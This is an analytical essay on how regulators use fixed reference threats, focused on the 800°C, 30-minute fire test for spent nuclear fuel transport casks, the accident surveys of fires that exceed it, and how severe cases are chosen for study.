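# Fixed reference threats and severe-case analysis: using a standard test that real events can exceed

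## What a reference threat is and why it may fall short of real events

Safety regulators often fix one standard threat, such as a fire, a solar storm or an attacking force, and require operators to show that their protection would withstand it. One example is the American rule for shipping spent nuclear fuel, the highly radioactive used fuel from power reactors. A container carrying it by road or rail must survive an 800°C fire for 30 minutes. An international panel wrote that requirement in 1964, American agencies had adopted it by 1968, and it has barely changed since.

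*A Compendium of Spent Fuel Transportation Package Response Analyses to Severe Fire* (Fort, Cuta and Adkins, 2017) reports that surveys of rail and road accidents found a small number of fires that were both hotter and longer than the regulatory test fire. None of them involved spent fuel. The report was written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which certifies the containers. The NRC left the test as it was and ran separate studies of what four of the most severe fires would have done to a container.

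The 800°C fire is a reference threat, meaning a fixed official scenario that an operator must show a safeguard can withstand. It is part of the container's design basis, the conditions that the law requires a designer to provide for. Engineers call anything worse "beyond design basis".

Here, a container "survives" the fire if it releases no more radioactive material than the regulations allow, even if it is damaged or leaks. That maximum is the acceptance limit, the amount of harm or release above which a safeguard counts as having failed. Fort and colleagues express releases as fractions of a quantity called A2. The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Package Certification Requirements*, defines A2 as the largest amount of radioactivity that may travel in a Type A package, the class of container for smaller quantities. Spent fuel far exceeds A2 and has to go in the stronger Type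 B package.

A reference threat is bounding for an event if it is at least as severe as that event in the effect that matters. For a fire, that effect is mostly the heat that enters the container, which depends on both temperature and duration. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a 1000°C fire delivers about twice as much heat per minute as an 800°C fire. A rough calculation, ignoring the heat that the container gives back, suggests that ten minutes at 1000°C would put in two-thirds as much heat as the regulatory half-hour at 800°C, and twenty minutes would put in a third more. In the open, the heat that a container receives also falls off quickly with its distance from the flames.

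An exceedance is a real or plausible event that is more severe than the reference threat in at least one respect. The ten-minute fire at 1000°C is an exceedance because it is hotter, even though the reference bounds its total heat. Exceedances are events to look into, and some will turn out to be harmless.

A safeguard's margin is the difference between what it must withstand and what it can withstand. If a container certified for 30 minutes in a fire could endure 50 minutes of the same fire, its margin is 20 minutes, and it would survive a 40-minute fire. Passing the test shows only that the margin is not negative. Learning more requires a severe-case study, which analyzes how a safeguard would fare in one particular event beyond the reference threat.

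### What a fixed reference is for

In *Why a Design Basis Threat?*, Burnett (1988) explains why he and his colleagues at the NRC invented a threat in the 1970s. The agency had concluded that nuclear plants needed guards and barriers against sabotage, but it knew of no credible threat to design them against. It therefore described a hypothetical attacking force, choosing the force's characteristics so that a plant designed to stop it would have the protection the agency wanted. The aim was an "appropriate, consistent, and effective" level of security at every plant.

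On this account, the reference is partly a standard for measurement. Burnett also called it a reasonable picture of a possible adversary, and such a picture needs correcting as the world changes. This can conflict with its use as a standard, which works best when it stays fixed. The NRC tried to serve both purposes by monitoring the threat every day and revising the reference when it saw reason to.

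Consistency means, first, that applicants get equal treatment. Every container designer faces the same fire, regardless of the container's routes or the designer's legal arguments. Methods can still differ. The NRC explains in its published answers about the attacking force that each plant develops a defensive strategy for its own site, which the agency then reviews.

A fixed reference also makes tests repeatable if it is specified in enough detail. The fire regulation specifies more than a temperature and a time. Flames must engulf the whole container, which sits one metre above the surface of the burning fuel. The pool of fuel must extend between one and three metres beyond the container's sides. The flames must radiate with at least 90% of the efficiency of a perfect emitter, and nobody may cool the container artificially afterwards. An applicant may substitute another thermal test that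 delivers the same total heat at the same average temperature. Two laboratories that follow these requirements should get similar results for the same container, and a buyer can compare designs tested years apart. Buyers can also compare designs across borders, since Fort and colleagues found the American thermal requirements equivalent to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Finally, a fixed test gives the NRC a clear basis for approval, because it can issue a certificate once the applicant shows that the container meets the limits under the prescribed conditions. The July 2026 proposal would keep the old tests available but let applicants skip them and argue instead from the likelihood and consequences of possible accidents. This would mainly benefit microreactors, small reactors that a truck could move with the fuel still inside. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Proposes Flexible Safety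 Demonstration for Transportation Package Certification* (2026) explains that an applicant who takes the new route must first get the NRC to accept the method, and that the agency issued no guidance on how it would judge a method or how far others could reuse it. Each new method would therefore reopen the argument about what counts as a severe enough fire, which experts had only once, in 1964, for the fixed test.

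### Why regulators leave it below the worst case

If worse fires happen, the obvious remedy is to raise the test's numbers. Regulators have several reasons for holding back, some stronger than others.

In the abstract of its study of a 2007 fire in the Newhall Pass tunnel in California, the NRC accepts that accidents more severe than its test are possible, but says that they are much less probable and that one involving spent fuel is less probable still. A survey of American road accidents from 1997 to 2008 gives this some support. Among more than 23,000 accidents with hazardous cargo, it found 23 fires severe enough to threaten a fuel container on a neighbouring vehicle. The NRC studied the tunnel fire anyway because such an accident, though unlikely, could have serious consequences.

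A stricter reference adds weight and expense to every container, including the great majority that will never be near a fire. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC points out that the extra shielding needed to meet the present radiation limit could make a microreactor package too large or heavy to move, and a stricter fire requirement could cause the same problem. Testing also costs money. In 2006 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, strongly endorsed full-scale tests under both regulatory conditions and credible worse ones. It opposed deliberately destroying containers with forces far beyond any credible accident, because it thought such tests would teach little for the money.

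A regulator can also ask only so much of one operator. A container designer controls the steel, seals and bolts, but not what the next train is carrying or how soon the fire brigade arrives. Other bodies deal with some of these risks. The US Department of Transportation requires at least one buffer car between radioactive cargo and other hazardous cargo, and a railway industry rule forbids trains with tank cars of hazardous material to pass spent fuel trains inside a two-track tunnel. Because such rules provide part of the protection, the container's reference threat does not have to cover every hazard. The limit is clearer in security, where a power company can hire guards but is not expected to defeat a foreign army.

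The remaining reason is that safeguards are expected to do better than the minimum. Thick walls that block radiation also heat up slowly, and the padded ends that absorb the impact of a crash also shield the seals from flames. This expectation is plausible, but it is a factual claim and can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, whereas rarity, cost and divided responsibility are grounds for accepting some risk. In the Newhall Pass study, the padded ends trapped heat after the fire had gone out, and the seals reached their highest temperatures only then.

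### Three claims about coverage

Defenders and critics of a reference threat often have different claims in mind when they disagree. The claim may be that the reference covers all events, that it covers all credible events, or that a safeguard that passes it would also survive a worse event. Each claim needs different evidence.

The fire test does not cover all real fires, and the NRC does not claim that it does. A single fire that delivers more heat to a container than the test does is enough to disprove such a claim.

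The claim about credible events is harder to assess because it depends on how one decides what is credible. Fort and colleagues acknowledge the worse fires in their introduction but later describe the same test as "a bounding fire for essentially all credible fire accidents". They took that passage from a 2009 NRC study, which immediately conceded that a rail tunnel fire might be among the more severe challenges. A Canadian paper, *Computational Fluid Dynamics Combustion Simulation of Transportation Package Performance*, also calls the test conditions bounding, but admits that reconciling a 30-minute test with fires that burn for hours takes careful explanation. The test can be bounding despite these long fires only if "credible" excludes most of them.

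The NRC's staff did offer grounds. They reviewed eight long-lasting rail fires between 1982 and 2001 and concluded that seven of them, all in the open, could not have engulfed a spent fuel container. Buffer cars would have kept the container too far away, the burning material was often gas (which forms a jet, not a pool), and firefighters came quickly. This is real evidence, but only about the railways of that period. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, a Californian ratepayers' group, objected in public comments that the NRC's later accident survey stopped in 2008, just before shipments of crude oil by rail multiplied. The agency replied that the survey reflected its period and did not indicate current accident rates, which is fair but concedes most of the objection. A reference that covered all credible fires in 2008 may not do so after rail traffic changes, even if the container and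 the test stay the same. The word "credible" also matters in security, where the NRC proposed in June 2026 to rebuild its rules around "credible risks".

Severe-case studies directly test the remaining claim, that a safeguard which passes would survive worse, but only for the case studied. In the most damaging of the four fires that the NRC studied, at the MacArthur Maze freeway interchange in California, the predicted release was about a quarter of one A2, within the regulatory limits. This is good evidence of margin for one container design in one fire. It does not show how often such fires occur, so it cannot establish that the reference covers all credible events. A bad result would not have refuted this either, since the fire might still have been too improbable to count as credible.

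Robert Halstead, who commented for the State of Nevada, raised these limits. The MacArthur Maze study used the GA-4, a container that to his agency's knowledge nobody had ever built at full scale. The study left out the NAC-LWT, the truck container that he said had carried most American shipments. The NRC answered that the GA-4 holds four fuel assemblies and the NAC-LWT holds one, so a GA-4 failure could do more harm. That is a sensible way to look for the worst release, but it does not show how the NAC-LWT's seals would behave in the same fire. Halstead also named fires that the NRC had not modelled, including the 2013 oil-train disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The agency replied that the compendium does not analyse every past accident.

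Halstead and the NRC also discussed the acceptance limit. Halstead wrote that at least one simulated container had failed in each of the four fires. The NRC answered that the potential releases met the regulatory requirements. Both can be right, because Halstead was counting containers with failed parts, while the NRC was considering how much material could escape. Fort and colleagues conclude that current rules give "a high degree of protection" in real transport accidents. Their four studies make that more likely, but the conclusion also needs support from the accident surveys because the studies did not examine every combination of container and fire.

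To combine a fixed reference with severe-case studies, a regulator first sets the reference and records what it leaves out. Analysts search the record of past events for ones that exceeded the reference, choose a few, model how the safeguard would perform in each, and compare the predicted harm with the acceptance limit. The regulator then decides whether to tighten the reference, add another control or change nothing, and repeats the exercise when the threat changes.

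Other fields have similar arrangements. Operators of the North American power grid must assess their networks against a benchmark solar storm, although stronger storms are possible. Nuclear plants must defend with "high assurance" against the NRC's hypothetical attacking force, but a real attacker, unlike a fire, can learn about the defences and come better prepared. Some AI developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they need stronger safeguards. They have also set safeguard standards, which specify those protections and the attackers they must resist. Some models have already crossed the thresholds.

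## Setting the reference values and recording what they leave out

To set a reference threat, experts have to turn scattered evidence about real events into a few fixed numbers. An account of how they did this for the container fire test survives, but it could easily have been lost. Fort and colleagues copied it from an unpublished draft history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) transport rules, which one of the draft's writers had emailed to a member of their team in 2014.

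### What the panel knew and what it chose

By 1963 the IAEA's experts were recommending a test of half an hour in an 800°C furnace. Part of their evidence came from the debris of large railway fires, which had melted zinc (melting point 419°C) and partly melted aluminium (660°C). Glass, which melts at about 1000°C, had sagged but not melted, and steel had stayed solid. This suggests that objects in those fires typically reached between 660°C and 1000°C, and 800°C is near the middle of that range. Debris gives only a rough estimate of a fire's temperature, however, because a thick piece of aluminium can stay solid in a much hotter flame if the fire ends before the metal has heated through.

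The experts knew that flames could be hotter than 800°C. Appleton and Servant reported in 1964 that most of the experts were thinking of a large fire from a spilled tank of petrol or kerosene, and considered temperatures of around 1000°C relevant. Bader analysed tests with open pools of burning fuel and found an average temperature of 1850°F (1010°C). He also warned that supposedly similar fires varied too widely for anyone to predict the temperatures in a particular one.

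The account gives several reasons for choosing a lower temperature. The highest temperatures usually came from "local torching", which heats one spot and so poses little threat to a large container. Fairbairn and George wrote that metal in a petrol fire reached the flames' temperature of 1000°C only in very small areas. Tests reported at the time suggested that open fires heated objects much as an 800°C oven did. Fairbairn and George also thought that severe transport fires "seldom last more than half an hour".

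The panel that drafted the rule met in mid-1964, before Bader published in 1965 and Fairbairn and George in 1966. Its members may have known the findings before publication, and the account says that Bader's work helped to establish the average temperature. Even so, a reader today cannot tell how much of this reasoning guided the decision and how much was used to defend it afterwards.

The panel's recommended wording set a minimum heat input to the container but did not specify how to produce it. The minimum was the heat from 30 minutes in surroundings at 800°C, with an emissivity of 0.9 (90% of a perfect emitter's radiation) and an absorptivity of 0.8 (the surface absorbs 80% of the radiation that reaches it). A laboratory could therefore use a furnace or a pool of burning fuel. Fairbairn and George liked that the pool needed only "home-made" facilities and that people could see it resembled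 a real transport fire.

### How much heat the lower temperature gives up

A perfect emitter radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin (Celsius plus 273) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 800°C, the panel's source would radiate 75 kilowatts per square metre, about half the 154 from Bader's average fire at 1010°C. An emissivity of 0.9 reduces the 75 kilowatts to 68, and a surface with an absorptivity of 0.8 absorbs about 54 of the 68.

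The container also radiates heat back, and radiates more as it warms. *Need for a Relook into the Thermal Test Criteria for Type-B Package* (Madhusoodan, Vinod Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the net radiated heat as εσ(T_f⁴ − T_s⁴), where ε is the flame's emissivity, T_f is the flame's temperature and T_s is the container's surface temperature. The table uses this formula with ε = 1.

| Fire temperature | Heat radiated (kW/m²) | Net heat into a surface already at 600°C (kW/m²) | Time to radiate as much as 30 minutes at 800°C |
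|---|---|---|---|
| 800°C | 75 | 42 | 30 minutes |
| 900°C | 107 | 74 | 21 minutes |
| 1010°C | 154 | 121 | 15 minutes |

The difference between heating at 800°C and at 1010°C grows as the container warms. A cold container takes in heat about twice as fast at 1010°C as at 800°C, but once its surface has reached 600°C, it takes in heat nearly three times as fast. Surroundings at 800°C also cannot heat a surface beyond 800°C unless the container itself burns.

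That ceiling can be used to test the belief that open fires heat objects much as an 800°C oven does. Madhusoodan and colleagues cite three tests in which the inside surface of a large object was above 925°C after 30 minutes in a pool fire of jet fuel. An 800°C oven could not have made it that hot. They also collect measurements of the heat that large pool fires give off, mostly between 100 and 160 kilowatts per square metre. They propose raising the standard test to 900°C with an emissivity of 0.95, which would increase the radiated heat by about half.

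Their main complaint is that the rule allows inconsistent tests. A designer who burns a real pool of fuel will probably expose the container to more than 800°C, whereas one who uses a furnace or a calculation can stop at exactly 800°C. Both satisfy the rule, but the containers are assessed at different temperatures, which weakens one of the main advantages of a fixed reference.

### Conditions that win some of the severity back

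Any parts of the container that catch fire must be left to burn out, and the container may not be cooled artificially, so heat can keep moving inwards after the flames have gone. The HI-STAR 100, an American rail container, has about 23 cm of steel behind 11 cm of polymer, and heat can take an hour or more to pass through that much steel. Early commentators on the test argued that, especially for large containers, 30 minutes of fire followed by natural cooling might be harsher than 60 minutes on a prescribed heating curve followed immediately by artificial cooling.

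A ban on cooling is probably pessimistic for a fire in the open. American guidance directs emergency crews to spray water on tank cars in a fire, and a container nearby might well get some too. But the ban compensates for the test's lower temperature only in the parts that heat up late. The outer polymer is likely to be hottest while the flames are still burning, so the ban doesn't offset the milder fire for that layer. A real fire at 1010°C that nobody put out or cooled for half an hour would be worse than the test for both the inner and outer parts of the container.

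Full engulfment is also harsher than many real fires, in which wind tilts the flames and leaves one side exposed to the air. The test sets both a minimum and a maximum pool size because flames from a small pool are thin and radiate weakly, while the centre of a very large pool gets too little oxygen.

The panel's absorptivity of 0.8 is closer to realism than to extra caution, because soot soon blackens the steel in a fire. Bajwa, Adkins and colleagues, in *Thermal Response of Various Spent Nuclear Fuel Transportation Cask Designs*, used 0.3 for clean stainless steel before a fire and 0.9 during it. At 0.3, the container would take in about 20 kilowatts per square metre, compared with 54 at the panel's value.

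The panel's wording covered only radiation, but the present American rule also requires designers to count the heat that moving hot gas carries to the surface. Madhusoodan and colleagues put this at about 20 kilowatts per square metre in a large pool fire.

Together, these conditions make the test harder than "800°C for 30 minutes" sounds. But there is no measured value for how much each one offsets the lower temperature, so nobody can add them up and conclude that the test equals a half-hour fire at 1010°C.

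### Choices for anyone setting a reference

Anyone setting a reference for a hazard must decide which quantity to fix. Ideally, it should be close to the cause of failure and something a laboratory can control. Peak temperature is a poor choice. In the three jet-fuel tests, the flames averaged between 870°C and 958°C near the bottom, with a maximum of 1280°C. A reference based on that maximum would radiate almost three times as much heat as one based on the middle test's average, and it would describe conditions that the object as a whole never met.

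Total heat is a better measure, but it isn't enough by itself. Surroundings at 500°C would radiate as much heat in just under two hours as the test fire does in 30 minutes, but they could never heat a seal to 600°C. The American rule therefore also requires substitute tests to match the test fire's average temperature.

"Average" also needs a definition, because the rule's 800°C is an average within one fire, taken over the flames and the half-hour, while Bader's 1010°C is an average across many fires. A good share of those fires were presumably hotter. Anyone who sets a reference at the average of past events accepts that many events will exceed it, and should state roughly what share they expect. That share is likely to be uncertain, given Bader's warning about how much fires differ.

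Half an hour is a reasonable duration for a fire from a sudden fuel spill in the open, but it has little bearing on a fire fed by a continuing leak. A rough calculation gives some support to the figure for spills. Petrol burns at 0.055 to 0.067 kilograms per square metre per second, according to measurements that Madhusoodan and colleagues compile, so a pool would have to be about 13 to 16 cm deep to burn for 30 minutes. Fuel spilled on open ground spreads into a much thinner layer and soon burns out. In the Howard Street tunnel in Baltimore in 2001, however, a hole less than 4 cm wide in a full tank car fed a fire whose worst phase lasted about three hours.

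The starting state is easy to overlook. American rules set the air temperature before a test at whatever value between −29°C and 38°C is worst for the feature under study. For a fire analysis, designers assume 38°C, still air, summer sun on the container and the highest normal internal pressure. The container is also already damaged, because the same specimen must first go through a nine-metre drop and a puncture test. Otherwise, a designer could pass the fire test with padding that a crash would have torn off.

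The rule also leaves out other combinations of hazards. It allows a separate, undamaged container for the immersion test, so no single container has to survive the crash, fire and immersion tests. It also omits tunnels, where hot walls can keep heating a container for hours after the fire is out and crews may be unable to reach it with water. In a computer model of the Baltimore fire, hot gas within three railcar lengths of the flames averaged about 500°C, so a container there could absorb a great deal of heat without a flame touching it.

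Some exclusions are unavoidable, because each added condition makes the combined event rarer and the test more expensive. Unless someone records the reason for each exclusion, readers can't tell whether a combination was left out because it was judged very unlikely, which others can check, or because nobody thought of it.

### What to write down at the time

A useful record lists the events already known to be worse than the reference, the reasons for leaving each one out, and the findings that should lead a successor to reconsider those decisions. The table below shows what such a record might have looked like for the fire test. The reasons come from the history that Fort and colleagues reproduce. That history mentions no triggers for revision, so the last column lists findings that would follow from the reasons.

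| Known or plausible exceedance | Reason for leaving it out | What should prompt a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Flames at about 1000°C | Metal reached such temperatures only locally, and open fires seemed to heat objects as an 800°C oven does | Measurements of large objects in pool fires that got hotter than 800°C |
| Fires longer than 30 minutes | Severe transport fires seldom lasted longer, and the test bans cooling | More long fires, or a change in the fuels that share the route |
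| Jets from a ruptured gas tank | A jet heats only a small part of a large container | Smaller containers, or designs with a vital seal where a jet could strike |
| Fires in tunnels | None given | Plans to send spent fuel through tunnels that flammable cargo also uses |

The tunnel row is the most informative. The history lists 13 matters that the 1964 panel discussed, from the choice of fuel to the effect of humidity on flames, but not tunnels. The panel may have thought tunnels too rare to mention, or may never have considered them.

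The first row shows why a trigger is useful. If the panel had recorded that its choice relied on open fires behaving like an 800°C oven, the jet-fuel tests would have been a clear signal to review that choice. The IAEA might still have kept 800°C because of the length of the test or the ban on cooling, but it would have had to state that reason.

Without such a record, later readers tend to mistake a convention for a worst case. Readers have made this mistake about the fire test and drawn opposite conclusions. The NRC's staff called the test "bounding" and were reassured. Madhusoodan and colleagues describe the IAEA's accident conditions as a simulation of the "worst accident scenario", observe that real fires are hotter, and conclude that the test temperature needs to change. Their measurements should be addressed, but their paper does not discuss the panel's reasons for going below 1000°C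 or the effect of the ban on cooling, and the panel knew about the gap they point out.

An older example comes from building regulation, where engineers test walls and floors in furnaces that follow a standard curve of temperature against time. Historians have found no document that justifies the points on the curve. In 1928 Simon Ingberg of the US National Bureau of Standards set fire to two buildings full of waste lumber in Washington and measured the temperatures inside. According to Fire Engineering's *Unlike Wine, Fire Tests Don’t Get Better with Age*, those temperatures differed significantly from the curve, yet Ingberg still called the furnace tests "equivalent" to his fire. He may have meant something defensible, such as a similar total amount of heating, but nobody can check a claim of equivalence without knowing which quantity the curve was supposed to match.

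Pope, Bajwa and Whittingham (2016) write in *Status Report on the Development of the Historical Technical Basis Document* that the IAEA began rebuilding the lost record in 2010 because the "corporate memory" behind the transport rules was disappearing. They also hoped a written history would spare later committees from reopening settled arguments. For the chapters on materials, packages and tests alone, Pope, Bajwa and colleagues (2013), in *Developing the Historical Technical Basis for the Material and Package Classification*, drew on more than 200 historical documents. These included papers that consultants had long been looking for in the IAEA's archives.

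The IAEA's member states have not agreed on where this knowledge belongs. The agency's advisory guide to the transport rules has traditionally mixed instructions with history and reasons. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) reports that an informal poll of the responsible committee in June 2023 split evenly on whether to take the history out. The committee went ahead with the removal and agreed to put the material in a separate "Safety Basis Document" or another suitable publication. This makes the guide shorter, but a designer who consults only the guide will see the numbers without the reasons.

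The IAEA published a new edition of the rules in December 2025. WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025), a summary by the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, lists no change to the fire test among the key changes. It does list new radioactivity limits with a ten-year transition, which suggests how long the industry may need to adapt when a basic number changes.

The planned document is meant to give the purpose of each paragraph of the rules, its justification and, where relevant, the need for it or its benefit. The plan does not ask for a list of known events that exceed the reference values, or for triggers for revising those values. A future committee could therefore learn why the panel chose 800°C but not what evidence would justify changing it.

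## Finding the events that exceed the reference and choosing which to study

In its 2006 report, *Going the Distance?*, the National Academies committee judged the rules for spent fuel containers generally adequate but noted that a very small number of long fires might breach a container. It therefore asked the NRC to analyse "very long-duration fire scenarios that bound expected real-world accident conditions" (quoted by Fort and colleagues). To do that, the NRC needed to know how often such fires happen and which ones to study in detail. It asked a contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, to count them, and the center's analysts published surveys of rail and road accidents in 2011.

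### How the analysts counted severe fires

The NRC's *Analysis of Severe Railway Accidents Involving Long Duration Fires* (2011) began with 410 accidents between 1997 and 2008 in which trains released hazardous material. It kept the 119 in which more than one car leaked, because 17% of those led to a fire, compared with 4% of single-car leaks. It classed nine of the 20 remaining fires as severe, meaning that they engulfed much of a railcar for an extended period and that most of the fuel came from a different car. The fuel criterion was included because a spent fuel container would add no fuel to a fire.

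Accident investigators mostly want to know why a train crashed, so their reports contain little about the fire that followed. The analysts settled for fires that seemed to cover at least 30% of a car's surface for at least 30 minutes, often judging from photographs. They also assumed that any fire crews put out quickly was small. At New Brighton, Pennsylvania, in 2006, 20 cars leaked ethanol that burned for about 48 hours. The analysts' estimates of how many cars burned in fuel from neighbouring cars ranged from three to 14.

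Dropping the single-car leaks also removed some relevant fires. The analysts describe one such fire, at Texarkana, Arkansas, in 2005, as an example of how material from one car can threaten cars on the next track.

The count of 23 severe fires among 23,106 accidents with hazardous cargo comes from the NRC's *Analysis of Severe Roadway Accidents Involving Long Duration Fires* (2011), which covers the same 12 years. Fires broke out in 477 of those accidents, and 140 of the fires involved more than one vehicle. To count as severe, a road fire also had to burn a liquid that could form a pool under another vehicle.

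Most road reports gave no fire duration, so the analysts inferred it from the amount of fuel spilled. They assumed that diesel burns down by about 4 mm a minute and estimated that the smallest pool able to engulf 30% of a truck container for half an hour would hold 212 litres. They excluded smaller spills. This threshold still includes too many fires, because fuel on an open road spreads too thinly to burn for that long. The analysts acknowledged that a 30-minute pool fire typically takes several hundred gallons (a gallon is 3.8 litres).

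Even a large spill can burn out quickly. In 2004 a tanker fell from an overpass at Elk Ridge, Maryland, and released about 33,000 litres of petrol. At the diesel burning rate, that fuel would last half an hour in a pool of 280 square metres, but less than three minutes if it spread to a depth of 1 cm.

Other criteria probably make the road count too low. The analysts rejected 27 fires because only one vehicle burned. But a tanker that burns alone may burn just as hot as one that sets fire to a passing car, and a container could have been where the car was.

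None of the three road fires that the NRC later studied in detail is among the 23. The Caldecott tunnel fire in California happened in 1982, before the survey period. The MacArthur Maze fire of 2007 burned a single petrol tanker. The Newhall Pass fire, also in 2007, involved more than thirty lorries, but its fuel was mostly produce and other food (Bajwa and Easton, 2010, *The MacArthur Maze and Newhall Pass Fires and their Implications*), so a search for hazardous cargo would miss it. The analysts listed the two 2007 fires separately, but anyone relying on the count of 23 would leave out the cases that the NRC considered most worth studying.

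### Two reviews of the same railways

In an earlier review, however, the NRC staff judged eight long rail fires, including the one in the Baltimore tunnel, less severe than the regulatory fire because none would have engulfed a container, although the one at Weyauwega, Wisconsin, burned for as long as 18 days. *Just How Risky Is It?* (Easton and Bajwa, 2010) reports that the staff found the eight fires among 1,700 releases of hazardous material between 1975 and 2005.

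The two reviews overlap from 1997 to 2005. For those years the staff list two fires and the contractor's analysts list five. They also disagree about a derailment at Eunice, Louisiana, in 2000. The staff concluded that the fire could not have engulfed a container, whereas the analysts thought burning fuel from other cars had probably engulfed about nine cars. Both could be right, because the staff assumed that a buffer car would separate the container from flammable cargo, and the analysts deliberately ignored the spacing rules.

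The staff's argument also depends on how trains derail. Easton and Bajwa say that cars generally fold up like an accordion, so two cars separated by more than two car lengths don't land side by side. At New Brighton, however, ten cars ended up in a heap on the riverbank. Buffer cars reduce the risk, but a severe derailment can still bring the cars they separate together.

### What a count of nine can support

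The rail analysts put the rate of severe fires at 6.2 per 10 billion freight train-kilometres, which they seem to have converted from a rounded rate per mile. Nine fires in the 6,725 million train-miles they list is 8.3 per 10 billion train-kilometres, a third higher.

Chance adds much more uncertainty than rounding. If severe fires happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any 12-year period follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ fires per period, the probability of exactly k fires is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. There is a 2.5% chance of nine or more fires if the average is 4.1, and of nine or fewer if it is 17.1. The 95% range for the true average is about 4 to 17, so the real rate could be less than half the estimate or nearly twice it.

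Missing records add to this. The analysts found no accident report for eight of the 20 rail fires, so they could not classify them. They also could not classify 49 of the 140 road fires. The last column below is calculated as if the unclassified fires were severe as often as the classified ones.

| Survey | Severe fires among those classified | 95% range from chance alone | Unclassified fires | Severe fires if the unclassified had the same share |
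|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, 1997–2008 | 9 of 12 | 4 to 17 | 8 | 15 |
| Road, 1997–2008 | 23 of 91 | 15 to 35 | 49 | 35 |

If all eight unclassified rail fires were severe, the count would be 17, with a range of its own from about 10 to 27.

It is also doubtful that the rail fires occurred at a steady rate, because nine of the 20 happened in the last three years of the survey, for reasons the analysts did not identify. All three fires from 2008 are unclassified, so the survey is least informative about the year that best represents current traffic.

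The road rate is 4.9 severe fires per 100 billion kilometres driven with hazardous cargo. The analysts had census figures for that distance only for 1997 and 2002 and estimated the other years, which is an extra weakness in this rate.

### What zero accidents can show

Nobody has documented a fire like these involving spent fuel. The farther spent fuel has travelled, the more reassuring that is. If a kind of accident happens three times per period on average, the chance of a period with none is e^(−3), or 5%. Seeing none in a period therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any average above three.

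In the NRC's road survey, vehicles carrying radioactive material of all kinds covered roughly 500 million miles between 1997 and 2008, and the analysts identified no severe fire among them. At the rate for hazardous cargo in general, that distance should produce 0.04 severe fires, or one about every 300 years at the same annual mileage. Even if radioactive cargo were ten times as prone to severe fires, the chance of seeing none would still be about two in three. The record rules out only rates more than about 75 times the general one. Spent fuel accounts for just part of the mileage, so its own record is weaker evidence.

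A clean record shows that such accidents are uncommon, but not whether a container would survive one, since no container has been through one.

Claims that an event never happened also need checking. Easton and Bajwa report that none of the 1,700 rail incidents released radioactive material, but the NRC's rail survey describes a 1997 fire at Delia, Kansas, that released a small amount from cargo other than spent fuel.

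### What "credible" would have to mean

Fort and colleagues call the test fire bounding for essentially all credible accidents, but they do not define "credible" there. They also acknowledge worse fires. The two statements could be consistent if "credible" means sufficiently probable, or if "bounding" refers to the heat that reaches the container rather than the temperature of the flames.

If trains carrying spent fuel travel 3 million kilometres in total, and severe fires occur at a rate of 8.3 per 10 billion kilometres, the chance that one of those trains has a severe fire is about 1 in 400. Because the rate is based on only nine fires, the chance could be as low as 1 in 900 or as high as 1 in 200. The chance of a fire that engulfs the container is smaller, especially on a train that carries no flammable cargo.

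Whether such an accident is credible depends on a cut-off, which a regulator needs to state in advance. Otherwise the regulator can call any inconvenient fire incredible after it happens. Fort and colleagues also write that "plausible arguments can be made" for a container being caught in a severe fire, so on this reading some accidents would have to be plausible but not credible.

They come closest to setting a cut-off when they say that the frequency of a long rail-tunnel fire involving spent fuel "essentially approaches zero". The accident record alone does little to support this, because one tunnel fire in 30 years is consistent with a true average of 0.03 to 5.6 fires per 30 years. The claim depends much more on the rules that keep flammable cargo and spent fuel apart.

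The comparison of heat works better. According to the NRC's rail survey, people often compare the peak temperature of a real fire with the test's 800°C, which is an average. Distance also matters, because a container that receives 5 kilowatts per square metre from flames some way off would need almost seven hours to receive the total that the test fire radiates in 30 minutes. It would lose heat throughout and never get close to 800°C. Many long fires in the open could therefore be milder for a container than the test.

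Tunnel fires are different because they can deliver more total heat than the test fire, even when their peak temperature is lower. Over the three-hour worst phase of the Baltimore fire, surroundings at the modelled average of 500°C would radiate about 1.6 times as much heat as the test fire. The NRC's own study predicted that seals in two of the three containers it modelled would exceed their temperature limits.

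The heat comparison supports the claim for most fires in the open, but tunnel fires have to be excluded as too improbable. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that the test delivers more heat than a container would receive in nearly all rail fires in the open, as long as buffer cars keep the container away from flammable cargo.

### Four ways to choose a case

An agency can model only a few events in detail. The simplest choice is the worst event on record, which nobody can dismiss as impossible and which leaves wreckage to check a model against. But which event is worst depends on the measure. The Weyauwega fire lasted up to 18 days, New Brighton released about 1.8 million litres of ethanol, and the Caldecott tunnel fire reached temperatures as high as 1,025°C. The Baltimore fire had much less fuel than New Brighton, but it burned in a tunnel, which held in the heat.

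A record is also likely to be broken. If fires are not becoming more or less severe, the worst of the next nine has an even chance of exceeding the worst of the last nine.

Analysts can allow for this by taking a real event and making it worse. The Baltimore fire was short of air, and its flames probably stayed at their peak temperature for less than an hour. The NRC modelled a well-ventilated version that lasted seven hours. In an earlier analysis, the agency had exposed a container to maximum temperatures for up to 150 hours, an assumption the National Academies committee recognised as very conservative.

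The fuel supply helps show how far such changes can reasonably go. The leaking tank car held about 108,000 litres, enough to feed a fire 4.3 litres a second for seven hours but only 0.2 litres a second for 150 hours. Paper in nearby boxcars would have added fuel, but it is hard to see how such a slow supply could have maintained peak temperatures for six days.

With enough measurements, analysts can fit a curve to past severities and estimate an extreme rarer than anything yet recorded. The power grid's benchmark solar storm, meant to occur about once in 100 years, is an example. "Once in 100 years" can sound more reassuring than it should, because an event with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. This method would not work for container fires at present, because the surveys contain few temperatures or reliable durations, and nine fires are too few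 to show how quickly fires become rarer as severity increases.

Banks also run reverse stress tests, in which they assume they have failed, for instance by running out of cash, and look for events that could have caused the failure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, recommended the practice in *Principles for Sound Stress Testing Practices and Supervision* (2009), after ordinary stress tests had prepared banks badly for the financial crisis.

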